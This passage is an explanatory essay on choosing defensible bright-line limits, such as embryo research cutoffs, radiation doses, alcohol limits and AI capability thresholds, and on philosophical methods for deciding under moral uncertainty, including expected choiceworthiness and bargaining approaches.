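# Choosing Defensible Bright Lines under Moral Uncertainty in Technology Governance

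## What a bright line is, and why gradual things get sharp limits

A bright line is a rule whose application depends on one easily checked fact, such as a day count or a measured dose. Legislatures and regulators set bright lines for many things that change gradually, including age, speed, pollution and embryo growth. Most of these limits attract no attention, but they become contentious when the stakes are high and someone asks why the limit is exactly where it is.

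Choosing the exact point is awkward because nothing important happens there. British law requires a laboratory to stop growing a human embryo after 14 days, but the embryo is much the same an hour after the deadline as an hour before. A nuclear worker feels nothing on passing the annual dose limit. A passenger could not notice the difference between a driver with 0.081 per cent alcohol in the blood and one with 0.079. Yet the laboratory, the plant operator and the police officer all need to know what they may do, and they could not work that out from an instruction to stop when it becomes wrong.

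### The basic terms

The alternative to a bright line is a standard, a rule that leaves judgement to whoever applies it. A 30 mph speed limit is a bright line, while "drive safely" is a standard, and two careful people can disagree about whether a given driver met it.

Bright lines also differ in what happens when they are crossed. A red line forbids something outright, such as selling alcohol to anyone under 18. In AI policy, a red line forbids a capability, a behaviour or a use. A trigger starts a duty, such as testing or reporting, but forbids nothing by itself. Justice Louis Brandeis listed dozens of American cutoffs in a 1928 US Supreme Court opinion, and several were triggers. One fire-inspection law applied to hotels with at least 50 rooms, and another law required a mine to provide a washroom if at least 20 employees asked for one.

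One regulation can contain both a trigger and a red line. Scientific American's *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* describes a graded rule that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in 2026 for radiation reaching the public. Below 25 millirem a year, a plant operator would have no duty to reduce the dose further. Between 25 and 100, the operator could weigh the costs of a reduction against its benefits. Doses above 100 would remain forbidden. The 25-millirem threshold is a trigger, and the 100-millirem limit is a red line. It is a mistake to attack the trigger as though it were a ban, or for an operator to treat the red line as an allowance to use up. Japan's Ministry of the Environment warns against the second mistake in its own guidance, which says operators must keep working to reduce exposure even when it is below the dose limit.

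A proxy is the measurable quantity a rule uses in place of what its makers care about. For example, a fairground ride operator cares whether the restraint will hold a child, but checks height because it is quick to measure. Proxies can go wrong in two ways. A minimum height rule is over-inclusive when it turns away a short, sturdy child who would have been safe, and under-inclusive when it admits a tall, slight child who could slip out.

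A landmark is a visible event or natural break on a continuum that a limit can be tied to. If a park closes at sunset, for example, visitors can tell when to leave with little need for a clock.

### Three established limits

The UK's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* bars licences to keep or use a human embryo after the primitive streak appears. The streak is a faint band of cells that marks the body's future long axis, and the Act treats it as present by the end of 14 days, counted from the day egg and sperm are mixed. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, jurisdictions that permit embryo research have largely adopted the same rule.

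The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends limiting radiation doses to 1 millisievert (mSv) a year for the public. For workers, it recommends a limit of 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, with no single year above 50 mSv (ICRPaedia, *Dose limits*). These limits exclude doses from natural background radiation and medical treatment. The United States instead allows its nuclear workers up to 50 mSv every year.

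Drink-driving laws commonly set the limit at 0.08 or 0.05 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, usually written as 0.08 or 0.05 per cent. EBSCO's research guide to the subject gives the higher figure, and Jordan adopted the lower one in 2025, according to WHO's *Jordan's new drink-driving law will save lives* (2025). A limit can still change substantially. For example, Singapore's home affairs ministry wants to lower its limit from 0.08 to 0.03, according to Sun's *Lower alcohol limits, jail for first-time drink-driving offenders proposed* (2026).

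### The sorites problem

The difficulty behind all three limits is called the sorites, from the Greek for "heap". Philosophers usually credit it to Eubulides, a Greek of the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives the argument in steps. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, two do not; if two do not, three do not; and so on, until a million grains do not make a heap either. The reasoning also runs backwards, from a million grains that plainly are a heap to a single grain that must be one too. A regulator faces the same problem with days instead of grains. If research on a one-day-old embryo is acceptable, and one more day never makes the difference, then research is acceptable at eight months. By the same reasoning, if research is unacceptable at eight months, it is unacceptable on day one. No limit seems justified,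 yet having no limit means accepting one of those two conclusions.

Philosophers disagree about whether vague words like "heap" have sharp boundaries. On the epistemic theory they do, but nobody can locate them. Most rival theories hold that within some range there is no fact about where the boundary falls. On either view, a regulator cannot look the boundary up, so somebody has to choose it. The Stanford lawyer Hank Greely made this point about embryos in 2016, in a passage quoted in Biopolitical Times' *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule*. He wrote that human development is seamless, but that people need to draw lines "even when – especially when – they do not naturally exist".

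When harms add up, the argument has a more definite flaw, because it is false that one more unit never matters. The NRC calculated that 100 millirem (1 mSv) a year raises a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 per cent to 20.35 per cent. If risk rises in a straight line with dose, as the NRC's model assumes, each single millirem a year accounts for about one extra death among 29,000 people exposed at that rate. That is too little for anyone to notice, but a hundred such steps bring the figure to about one in 290. The hundredth millirem is no worse than the ninety-ninth, but the total justifies a limit, which has to be set somewhere.

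This repair works less well for embryos, because nobody has a unit of moral importance that adds up day by day. People who believe that an embryo has full moral status from fertilisation also reject the first step of the series.

### Three kinds of doubt

Anyone who sets a limit does so under doubt about the facts, doubt about values and doubt about what other people will do.

Doubt about the facts concerns how much harm occurs at a given level, and radiation is the standard example. High doses cause cancer, but below a few hundred millirem researchers struggle to distinguish cancers caused by radiation from the many that would have occurred anyway. An executive order of May 2025 called the NRC's straight-line model "flawed". The NRC kept the model, reasoning that no alternative had enough scientific agreement behind it to be used for regulation. Large recent studies of nuclear workers suggest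 some added risk even below 100 millirem. Research can reduce this kind of doubt, though often slowly.

Doubt about values concerns how bad a harm is, or who counts as harmed. Two embryologists can agree on all the biology and still disagree about whether an embryo has a claim to protection. A person who knows all the relevant biology can also be unsure which moral view is right, which philosophers call moral uncertainty. The same kind of doubt arises over ordinary risks. In the US, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration regards a risk of one death among 1,000 workers as significant. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health is stricter, and calls for cuts in exposure once the added risk passes one cancer among 10,000 workers. These thresholds differ at least tenfold, and further study of how carcinogens work would not close the gap, because it reflects different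 judgements about how much risk workers should have to bear.

The people who write a rule also have to guess how others will respond to it, and those others may include rival firms, foreign governments and the next legislature. The NRC's existing rules require operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" below the limit. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Scientific American that in practice people drove doses as low as possible and the word "reasonable" got lost. The proposed replacement could cause the opposite error. Plants now keep public doses well under 25 millirem, and Amir Bahadori, who directs the nuclear engineering programme at Kansas State University, is not sure they would continue to without the pressure.

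The choice of number can help with this. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both head for the big clock, each expecting the other to think of it. An option that people settle on in this way is called a focal point, and a round number or a well-known landmark can serve as one.

### What makes a limit defensible

Brandeis's list of hotels and mines comes from *Louisville Gas Co. v. Coleman*, a dispute over a Kentucky tax. The state charged 20 cents per $100 to record a mortgage of five years or more and nothing for a shorter one, so a 60-month loan was taxed but an otherwise identical 59-month loan was not. The majority struck the scheme down as arbitrary. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, joined by Brandeis and two other justices. Holmes wrote that any such line looks arbitrary if one ignores the need for it, and that it might nearly as well sit a little to either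 side. But when a line is necessary and logic cannot fix it precisely, he argued, courts should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

Mary Warnock, the philosopher who chaired the committee behind the 14-day rule, said in 2017 that the committee had not chosen the number at random but could have chosen another, "though not very greatly different".

We can call a limit defensible if the people who set it can give reasons for using a sharp limit at all, for the range in which it falls, and for the exact point they chose within that range.

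We can justify the range only if we know what the limit is for. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, imagines a hundred women standing in order of height and asks where the tall ones begin. The question has no sensible answer until we know whether "tall" means able to reach a certain shelf or able to play professional basketball, and what will happen to the women on each side of the line. Kolber complains that courts often give jurors an equally hopeless task, such as separating reckless manslaughter from reckless murder without knowing the sentence for either.

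Holmes would let the legislature set the exact point anywhere within the reasonable range. That may be right for a court, but a regulator whose limit has to last needs a reason for the exact number, because an opponent who prefers a slightly different one can claim the same latitude. The reason can be modest. A landmark may lie close by, the number may be easy to count, or neighbouring countries may already use it. Such reasons don't show that the number is the best one on the merits, but they give some cause to stop there and not a little further on.

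Having a cut-off at all needs its own defence, and here the majority in the Kentucky case had a better argument than Holmes allowed. The justices accepted that a state might tax short loans less, but they objected to charging nothing on one side of the line and the full tax on the other. Brandeis noted that Oklahoma had a gentler scheme, with a rate that rose in steps from 2 cents for loans under two years to 10 cents for those of five years or more. He also described an inheritance tax under which a legacy of $10,000 left the heir $9,700, while a legacy of $10,001 left $9,600.96. Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, calls rules like this "bumpy", meaning that a tiny change in the facts sometimes produces a large change in the outcome and sometimes none. He compares the smooth alternative to a dimmer switch. On this view, the law must draw lines, but crossing one need not change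 the outcome so sharply.

Katz and Sandroni, in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, are more doubtful about smoothing. Treating in-between cases in an in-between way requires ranking them by degree. They argue that this is generally impossible, and that courts therefore treat things as one or the other. Their argument is weaker where an instrument can measure degree. Penalties can rise with blood alcohol, and Singapore's proposal includes possible jail for first offenders with very high readings. But the police must still decide whether to charge the driver at all. An embryo experiment leaves even less room for smoothing, since it either continues past day 14 or stops.

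### Why people want limits on frontier AI

AI capability is gradual, and governments and companies are now trying to set limits on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can support many applications. Frontier models are the most capable of these. The same model can write software, help with scientific analysis and draft a letter, so a limit on one narrow use does not cover everything it might do.

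The case for limits rests on possible harms that are severe and sometimes irreversible, and Bommasani and colleagues note that experts disagree about how likely these are. The other two kinds of doubt also apply. People disagree about how much benefit to give up to reduce a risk of unknown size, and any developer that holds back can't be sure its competitors will do the same.

One common proposal is a capability threshold, a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires safeguards or a halt. AI ability has no agreed unit, a problem that the dose limit and the alcohol limit mostly avoid, so policymakers have often used proxies such as the amount of computation behind a model or the number of people who use it. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advise governments to prepare to replace the metric as well as update the number.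 British embryo law has begun to face a similar problem, because scientists can now build models of early embryos from stem cells, and these have no day of fertilisation from which to count.

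## Deciding whether to use a fixed limit at all

A police officer has less to decide when enforcing a speed limit than when enforcing "drive safely." The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, considers an officer enforcing a 55 mph limit. She only has to find out how fast the car was going. She has no power to decide what speed should be unlawful or whether to excuse a careful driver on an empty road. If she is instead told to ensure safe driving, she has to decide both.

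### What a rule commits people to

Schauer describes rules as "entrenched" generalisations. Legislators who set the minimum driving age at 16 want responsible drivers, and they know that some 15-year-olds would drive well and some 17-year-olds will drive badly. An official who treated the age as a rule of thumb would license a responsible 15-year-old, but one who treats it as a rule refuses, even though the refusal does nothing for road safety. On Schauer's account, having a rule means refusing in such cases. If officials always looked past the number to its purpose, the number would not affect their decisions.

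A fixed limit can require officials to reach results that they can see are wrong. The usual justification for accepting this is that rules make the law predictable. Schauer thinks people often overstate this benefit, and he puts more weight on rules as a way of allocating power. A fixed limit takes a decision away from whoever would otherwise make it case by case, which appeals to a legislature that distrusts its officials' judgement or expects companies to out-argue them.

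Schauer also describes a compromise in which officials judge each case on its merits but count the value of having a rule among those merits. A police officer might then ticket a careful driver doing 60 but spare one who is rushing a passenger to hospital. The officer still decides when to set the rule aside, so the compromise is little help to a legislature that wanted to take that decision from her.

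A rule can cover cases it shouldn't or miss cases it should cover, and the first mistake seems easier to correct. Schauer imagines a restaurant with a "no dogs" rule. Admitting a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule, while turning away a bear extends it to something its author never mentioned, which seems to claim more authority. Schauer warns that this depends on which mistakes by officials one fears more. Still, a regulator who is unsure how broadly to draw a rule has some reason to draw it broadly and provide a procedure for exceptions.

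### The costs on each side

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) treats the choice as an economic problem. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, but they leave much of a standard's content for a court or an inspector to settle afterwards, by deciding what was "reasonable". Rules cost more to write, because somebody has to do the research and choose a number. Standards cost more to apply, because people have to guess what a court would say and courts have to work it out in each case. The more often the same question comes up, the stronger the case for answering it once in advance. People can also find out what a rule requires more cheaply, so they are more likely to comply.

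The choice between a rule and a standard should take into account over-inclusion and under-inclusion as well as the cost of writing and applying the law. A rule does not always produce more of these errors than a standard because, as Kaplow points out, how detailed a law is and when its content is set are separate matters. A speed rule can set different limits for lorries, rain and darkness, and a judge applying a standard may consider only speed. Someone who complains that a limit is crude may want a more detailed rule rather than a standard.

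### How likely must harm be?

The costs of the two mistakes also determine how likely harm has to be before it makes sense to forbid something. Suppose an authority has to decide when to close a bridge to lorries in high winds. Let p be the probability that a lorry will overturn in the next hour if the bridge stays open. Closing the bridge is a mistake if nothing would have happened, which has probability 1 − p, and the mistake costs C_over in delays. Keeping it open is a mistake if a lorry overturns, which costs C_under. Closing has the lower expected cost when

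p × C_under > (1 − p) × C_over,

which rearranges to

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under).

If an unnecessary closure and an overturned lorry each cost £20,000, the cutoff is 20,000 / 40,000, or 50 per cent. If the accident costs £1.98 million, 99 times as much as the closure, the cutoff is 20,000 / 2,000,000, or 1 per cent. The authority should then close the bridge even when the risk is just above 1 per cent, although almost all closures at that level of risk will prove unnecessary.

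To turn this into a limit, the authority needs to know how the probability rises with the wind. Suppose it is 0.5 per cent at 55 mph, 1 per cent at 60, 2 per cent at 65 and 50 per cent at 90. The bridge should then close at 60 mph under the unequal costs, rather than at 90 as it would if the costs were equal.

Legal scholars use the same formula for standards of proof, with a wrongful conviction in place of an unnecessary closure. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 90 per cent. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, derives a cutoff for murder by counting every three years in prison as one unit of severity. A 30-year sentence then makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad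 as a wrongful acquittal, so the cutoff is 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

Günther's cutoff can never fall below half, and he objects that rival accounts could have a judge convict someone who is probably innocent. Safety regulators often act on small probabilities, which they can do because closing a bridge punishes nobody. If the authority prosecutes a driver for ignoring the closure, the 1 per cent figure justifies the ban, but the court still needs strong proof that the driver broke the ban.

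The formula counts only the harm from mistakes, and a fuller version would include the benefits of correct decisions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The ratio of unnecessary closures to accidents also depends on the weather, so a 1 per cent cutoff will not necessarily produce 99 unnecessary closures for every accident. If the wind were always either very light or ferocious, a 60 mph limit would lead to few mistakes of either kind. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) makes the same point about criminal trials. The ratio of guilty defendants freed to innocent ones convicted depends partly on how well juries can tell them apart, though many people assume that requiring 91 per cent certainty would free ten guilty defendants for each innocent one convicted.

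### When a crude rule beats a careful engineer

Now suppose the authority could instead employ engineers to close the bridge whenever crossing was "unsafe". They would consider gusts, wind direction and the traffic, and they would make fewer mistakes than a wind gauge. Here are some invented costs for ten years, in millions of pounds:

| | 60 mph rule | Engineers, left alone | Engineers, under pressure |
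|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Applying it | 0.10 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Unnecessary closures | 6.00 (300 hours) | 4.00 (200 hours) | 3.00 (150 hours) |
| Overturned lorries | 3.96 (two) | 1.98 (one) | 5.94 (three) |
| Total | 10.56 | 10.98 | 13.94 |

Left alone, the engineers cut the cost of mistakes from £9.96 million to £5.98 million. The rule still costs slightly less overall, because applying the standard requires someone to be on duty day and night. The last column adds haulage firms that telephone whenever a closure looks likely. Each caller gives a plausible reason why a particular lorry could cross safely, and the engineers sometimes give in. As a result, they close the bridge less often and miss two more accidents. The firms could telephone about the 60 mph rule too, but they could only dispute the gauge reading.

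The result depends on how much judgement costs. If engineers already on the payroll could do the job for £100,000 a year, the standard would cost £6.98 million, or £9.94 million under pressure, and would beat the rule either way. The standard is more likely to be the better choice for a bridge where high winds are rare, as Kaplow's point about frequency implies.

### The complaint about near-identical cases

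The most serious objection to bright lines is that every one of them seems certain to violate a basic demand of fairness, which is to treat like cases alike. For example, a driver who reaches the bridge as the gauge touches 60 has to wait, while the lorry just ahead crossed at 59, even though there is no important difference between them.

The reply builds on Holmes's point that a line can be arbitrary within a reasonable range. Suppose reasonable people disagree about the cost of an accident by a factor of two in either direction. Doubling the cost lowers the cutoff to about 0.5 per cent, which corresponds to a wind speed of 55 mph. Halving it raises the cutoff to about 2 per cent, or 65 mph. The authority can defend any limit between 55 and 65, so its choice of 60 is partly arbitrary. A limit of 90 would be indefensible, because it would imply that an overturned lorry is no worse than an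 hour's delay. The waiting driver has a real grievance if the whole range is wrong. But if the complaint is only that the limit should have been 61, another driver could object to 61 in the same way.

Standards have a fairness problem too. Two engineers on different shifts may treat identical winds differently, and the drivers would probably never find out. With a fixed limit, everyone can at least see the unfairness. But that visibility doesn't justify a larger jump in consequences than the limit needs, so Kolber's objection to bumpy laws still applies.

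### Bunching, false safety and drift

People change their behaviour to stay on the favourable side of a limit, and economists call the resulting cluster of cases bunching. They first used bunching to study taxes and have since applied it to welfare programmes, education and regulation, according to Kleven's review, *Bunching* (2016). Bunching can mean that a limit is working, as when drivers slow to 54 mph because the limit is 55. It is a problem when people alter the measured quantity without reducing the harm, or give up something useful to stay under the limit.

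A Finnish tax shows how large the second effect can be. From 1973 to 2009, firms with annual capital depreciation above €50,500 paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher than firms just below that amount. Using records of all Finnish firms from 1996 to 2016, Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju estimated in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (2026) that the threshold reduced the number of firms above it by 18 per cent. The shortfall extended to firms with depreciation more than eight times the threshold, where a search for clustering just below it would not detect the effect.

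A firm that limits its growth to stay below a threshold this year starts next year smaller, and the missed growth accumulates. Jysmä and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which firms are either small or large. Suppose a tenth of small firms become large each year and a tenth of large firms shrink. Half of all firms will then be large in the long run. If a threshold deters one in five of the firms that would have grown, only 8 per cent of small firms grow each year, and the share of large firms settles at 8/18, or 44 per cent. The tax they studied lowered employment, capital and output by about 10 per cent among the firms it affected. Standard methods detected almost no effect, because they counted firms that had stayed small to avoid the tax as unaffected.

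This was a tax, and firms may respond differently to a safety rule. But the evidence suggests particular caution about thresholds that trigger duties. Even if such a threshold forbids nothing, it can discourage people from crossing it if the duties above it are expensive.

A different failure comes from taking the limit too seriously. Alexander argues in *The deceptive nature of rules* that rules work best when people understand them "in a way that is not quite true". Everyone has to act as though 60 mph really mattered, or the haulage firms will start arguing again. But a driver who believes that may conclude that a 59 mph wind is safe, when the chance of an accident is still nearly 1 per cent an hour. The authority chose 60 by weighing costs and never found that lower winds were harmless. Radiation regulators try to prevent this misunderstanding by pairing the dose limit with a duty to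 reduce doses further.

Limits also go out of date. If lorries become taller and lighter, a 60 mph wind becomes more dangerous, but the number on the sign stays the same. The problem is acute in AI. Bommasani and colleagues warn that limits on training computation may need very frequent updates, because better algorithms achieve more with the same amount. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that even a threshold that adjusts over time has problems if it applies to individual models, and favours regulating the companies that build them instead.

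According to DeCew's review of his work, Schauer thinks a poor fit doesn't make a rule defective but does raise the question of whether to keep or revise it. The rigidity that makes rules useful also makes them hard to revise. If officials can easily change a number when the technology changes, they can also easily change it when a company complains.

### When a standard is the better choice

The case for a standard is strongest when cases are rare or very different from one another, because the research behind a rule would seldom be reused. It is also strong when nothing measurable tracks the harm closely, or when people can easily satisfy the measure without reducing the harm. Fast-changing technology often has these features. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) proposes standards for AI training partly because rules can quickly become obsolete. It notes that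 courts in some fields can borrow technical guidelines to make a standard more precise, but that dominant firms may shape those guidelines in their own favor.

The standard also needs someone competent and reasonably independent to apply it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI policy that let companies decide whether it covered them, and many concluded that it did not. Without such a judge, even a crude fixed limit may work better than a standard.

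A regulator can also use a limit backed by a standard. The European Union's AI Act, as Bommasani and colleagues described it in 2025, by default treats a model as posing systemic risk if its training used 10^25 computing operations. But the regulator can also consider other evidence, such as test results or whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can raise an alert about a model that doesn't meet the numerical criteria. Bommasani and colleagues think training computation works best as a first filter that is easy to apply, for choosing which models to examine more closely.

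When a fixed limit is combined with a standard, it matters whether the standard can loosen the limit or only tighten it. The bridge authority could close the bridge automatically at 60 mph and let an engineer close it sooner, but not let her reopen it while the wind stayed above 60. She could then close it for a dangerous crosswind at 50 mph, which the rule alone would miss. Haulage firms might still press her to keep the bridge open at 55 mph, but they would have no reason to press her at 62, because she could not reopen it.

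## Choosing a limit when people disagree about what is wrong

The bridge authority's critics could disagree by a factor of two about the cost of an overturned lorry, but they all agreed that the accident was bad. People disagree much more deeply about embryos, which one person may give the moral status of an adult and another the status of a few skin cells. The same formula would therefore lead them to very different limits.

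An official may be unsure which moral view is right, or citizens may each be sure and disagree with one another. These problems are easy to confuse, but Barrett and Schmidt (2024) point out in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* that philosophers have developed separate theories for them. Theories of moral uncertainty concern what an individual should do given her own doubts, while theories of public justification concern which laws a government may enforce on people who reasonably disagree. A survey can't turn the second problem into the first. If it finds that 10 per cent of citizens believe full protection begins at fertilisation, the official learns how common that view is, but not how likely it is to be true.

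Some philosophers deny that an official's moral doubts should affect her decision at all. Brian Weatherson, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, thinks people who act on such doubts care too much about being right and too little about the people their choice affects. The usual reply is that the official has to decide somehow and has only her uncertain beliefs to go on.

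### One official's doubts in numbers

Suppose an official has to decide how long laboratories may keep embryos for research. She thinks a developing human gains a person's full protection at some point, but she doesn't know when. Here are her credences, or degrees of belief, with invented figures:

| When full protection begins | Credence |
|---|---|
| At fertilisation | 10% |
| At the end of day 14, with the primitive streak | 30% |
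| On some day in the first 100, each equally likely | 20% |
| When it has the right kind of mind, well after day 100 | 40% |

The simplest method, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to act on the view she finds most credible. That is the view about minds, so she would allow research for at least 100 days.

But suppose she then notices that this view comes in two versions. One requires only a capacity to feel, the other requires self-awareness, and she gives each 20 per cent. The primitive-streak view, at 30 per cent, is now the one she thinks most likely. The limit therefore drops to 14 days, even though she has learned nothing about embryos and both versions would allow everything the original view allowed.

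In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) regard this dependence on how one counts theories as the method's deepest flaw. Its defenders have suggested counting two theories as one only if they could never disagree about any choice. By that test, most people would have very little credence in their favourite theory. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a woman with 2 per cent credence in one theory and 1 per cent in each of 98 variants of its rival. The method would require her to act on the first theory, even though she is 98 per cent sure it is wrong.

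She could instead choose whatever is most likely to be right, however many theories support it. Our official would then allow research until day 50, when her credence that the embryo has full protection reaches 50 per cent (10 + 30 + 10). This avoids the counting problem but ignores the stakes. On day 49 she would approve an experiment of modest value while thinking it almost as likely as not to be a grave wrong against a person.

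Both methods also rule out some sensible compromises. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare matters a great deal and that it doesn't matter at all. Of her three options, two are each fine on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while the third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems the sensible choice, although Susan is certain that it is wrong. A middle limit can likewise seem sensible even when no moral theory picks out that number.

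### Weighing each view by its credence

MacAskill and colleagues recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness, where "choiceworthiness" means how strongly a moral view favours an option. The official scores an option on each view, multiplies each score by her credence in that view, and adds up the results:

expected choiceworthiness = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ

Here c₁ is her credence in the first view and v₁ is the option's score if that view is right. She picks the option with the highest total. Ted Lockhart defended a version of this method in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), the book that drew sustained attention to the subject. The method treats moral doubt like doubt about the weather, and the formula for closing the bridge was a simple case of it.

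Suppose a lethal experiment on a being with full protection is a wrong of 1,000 units. Each experiment brings a benefit of 200 units, whatever the embryo's age, and doing nothing scores zero. The official should allow the experiment if 200 is more than 1,000 times her credence that the embryo has full protection. Oddie, in *Moral uncertainty and human embryo experimentation*, derives the same condition. Her credences give these results:

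| Day of research | Credence in full protection | Expected wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 102 |
| 7 | 11.4% | 114 |
| 14 | 12.8% | 128 |
| 15 | 43.0% | 430 |
| 21 | 44.2% | 442 |
| 28 | 45.6% | 456 |

The expected wrong rises by two units a day until day 14, jumps by 302 overnight, and then rises by two a day again. She should allow research only until the end of day 14.

The leap also keeps the limit stable when people disagree about the benefits. Any benefit between 128 and 430 units leads to the same 14 days, so two officials could differ by a factor of three and still agree on the limit. If she had no special belief about the primitive streak and spread that 30 per cent evenly over the first 100 days as well, the expected wrong would rise by five units a day with no leap. A benefit of 200 would then put the limit at about day 20 and a benefit of 250 would put it at day 30, so every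 new claim about the value of research would be a reason to move it.

The jump comes from the official's beliefs, not from the embryo itself. A visible event that she thought morally irrelevant would produce no jump, though it might still be a convenient place to stop. For someone who gives the streak view no credence, this calculation provides no moral reason to stop at day 14.

Oddie would object to the figure of 200. If a benefit of 200 units can outweigh a 12.8 per cent chance of a 1,000-unit wrong, then a benefit just over five times as large could justify a lethal experiment on an unwilling adult. Most people would reject such an experiment for any benefit that research is likely to bring, so the true benefit must be much smaller relative to the wrong. At 50 units, the official would have to forbid research even on day 1. Oddie concludes that people who are moderately unsure about embryos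 have to side with those who give them full moral status.

She can't avoid this conclusion by saying that an embryo has only some moral weight. Oddie shows that the answer is the same whether an embryo certainly has a tenth of a person's weight or has a one-in-ten chance of having all of it. She could argue that her credence should be far lower, but then her position depends on that argument about embryos. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, complains that philosophers have been too simplistic in drawing practical conclusions from moral uncertainty.

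### Putting different views on one scale

The four views in the embryo example can be compared on one scale because a lethal experiment on a person is equally bad under all of them. They differ only on when the embryo counts as a person. Comparison is much harder if the official is also unsure whether morality is about welfare or about duties. A utilitarian might count the patients a treatment would save, while a Kantian would ask whether the experiment uses someone merely as a means. It isn't clear how many patients saved would equal one such violation, or whether the question makes sense.

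The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several proposed solutions. One is to look for common ground, as in the embryo example, but many theories share too little of it. Another is to assume that all moral theories use one universal scale. Critics doubt that such a scale exists, and ask what evidence could favour one theory over another if both rank every possible act in the same order but assign the acts different numbers.

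Other repairs give each theory equal influence before weighting it by credence. Lockhart did this by treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large on every view. In the embryo case, that makes a lost experiment as serious for one side as a killing is for the other, and the limit moves from day 14 to day 50. The official's calculation no longer reflects how much more is at stake on one view than on another, which is what made the method attractive.

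Lockhart's repair can also let an option nobody would choose affect the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give scores for four grant applications on two views, one that counts all animals and one that counts only humans:

| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
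| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

With equal credence in the two views, Lockhart's method favours the disease programme if nobody submits the rat experiment. Adding the experiment widens the gap between the best and worst options on the first view from 10 to 70. The differences among the other three applications then count for less on that view, and the method favours cash instead. A lobbyist could exploit this by submitting an absurd proposal. It reduces the problem to equalise the variance of each theory's scores across all possible options, instead of the range across the available ones, but someone then has to decide how to count infinitely many options.

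### A tiny credence in an enormous wrong

Suppose someone persuades the official to give 0.1 per cent credence to the view that destroying any embryo is a wrong of a million units. That adds 1,000 units to the expected wrong on every day and rules out all research, although she is 99.9 per cent sure that the view is false. If she then gives the same credence to a view on which blocking medical research is a wrong of two million units, the calculation favours allowing research at any age. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. MacAskill and colleagues concede that the method breaks down completely when the stakes are infinite, because almost every option has some chance of being infinitely wrong and some chance of being infinitely right.

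She might give extreme views zero credence. But then no evidence could change her mind, which MacAskill and colleagues consider overconfident about positions that serious philosophers have held. Or she could ignore any probability below, say, 1 per cent. She would then need to defend that cutoff, and small probabilities add up. A regulator who ignored every risk below 1 per cent could approve a hundred projects, each with an independent 0.9 per cent risk of disaster, and so accept a 60 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

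Another fix is to cap how much any outcome can count. This keeps values from growing without limit, but extra victims hardly matter once an outcome is near the cap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether saving a third person's life should count for less because one has already saved two others.

MacAskill and colleagues reply mainly that tiny probabilities of vast harm cause the same problem when all the uncertainty is about facts, and they expect one solution to work for both moral and factual uncertainty. This defends the theory against its rivals, but a regulator who needs a limit this year still has to choose a cap or a cutoff. In Oddie's own, more encouraging example, it is still permissible to eat chips even if there is a very remote chance that potatoes have the moral weight of persons. Weighing by expected value gives that result as long as nobody assigns astronomical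 weight to the potato's possible moral claim.

### Letting the views bargain

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) suggests that the official imagine a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. Hers would have 10 delegates for fertilisation, 30 for the primitive streak, 40 for the view about minds and 20 scattered over the first 100 days. The delegates can trade votes and propose compromises before each votes for one option. They believe that a lottery will pick the winner with chances equal to the vote shares, but the option with the most votes actually wins.

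The imaginary lottery gives a majority a reason to bargain. If the ten delegates who want the limit set at fertilisation get no concessions, they will vote for a total ban, and the others will fear a 10 per cent chance of it. Claiming that the stakes are enormous does not give a view more delegates, so a view with very low credence has little influence.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make a version of this idea exact with a formula from economics called the Nash bargaining solution. For two views, it picks the option that maximises

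(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

where p is the credence in each view, u is the option's value on that view, and d is the value of whatever happens if there is no deal. Suppose the official is evenly split between a view that favours a ban and one that favours a 100-day limit. Each scores its favourite as 1, the other's favourite as 0 and a middle limit as 0.4. If failure to agree counts as 0 for both, the ban and the 100-day limit each have a product of zero, while the middle limit has 0.4 and wins. Expected choiceworthiness, using the same scores, would favour either extreme at 0.5.

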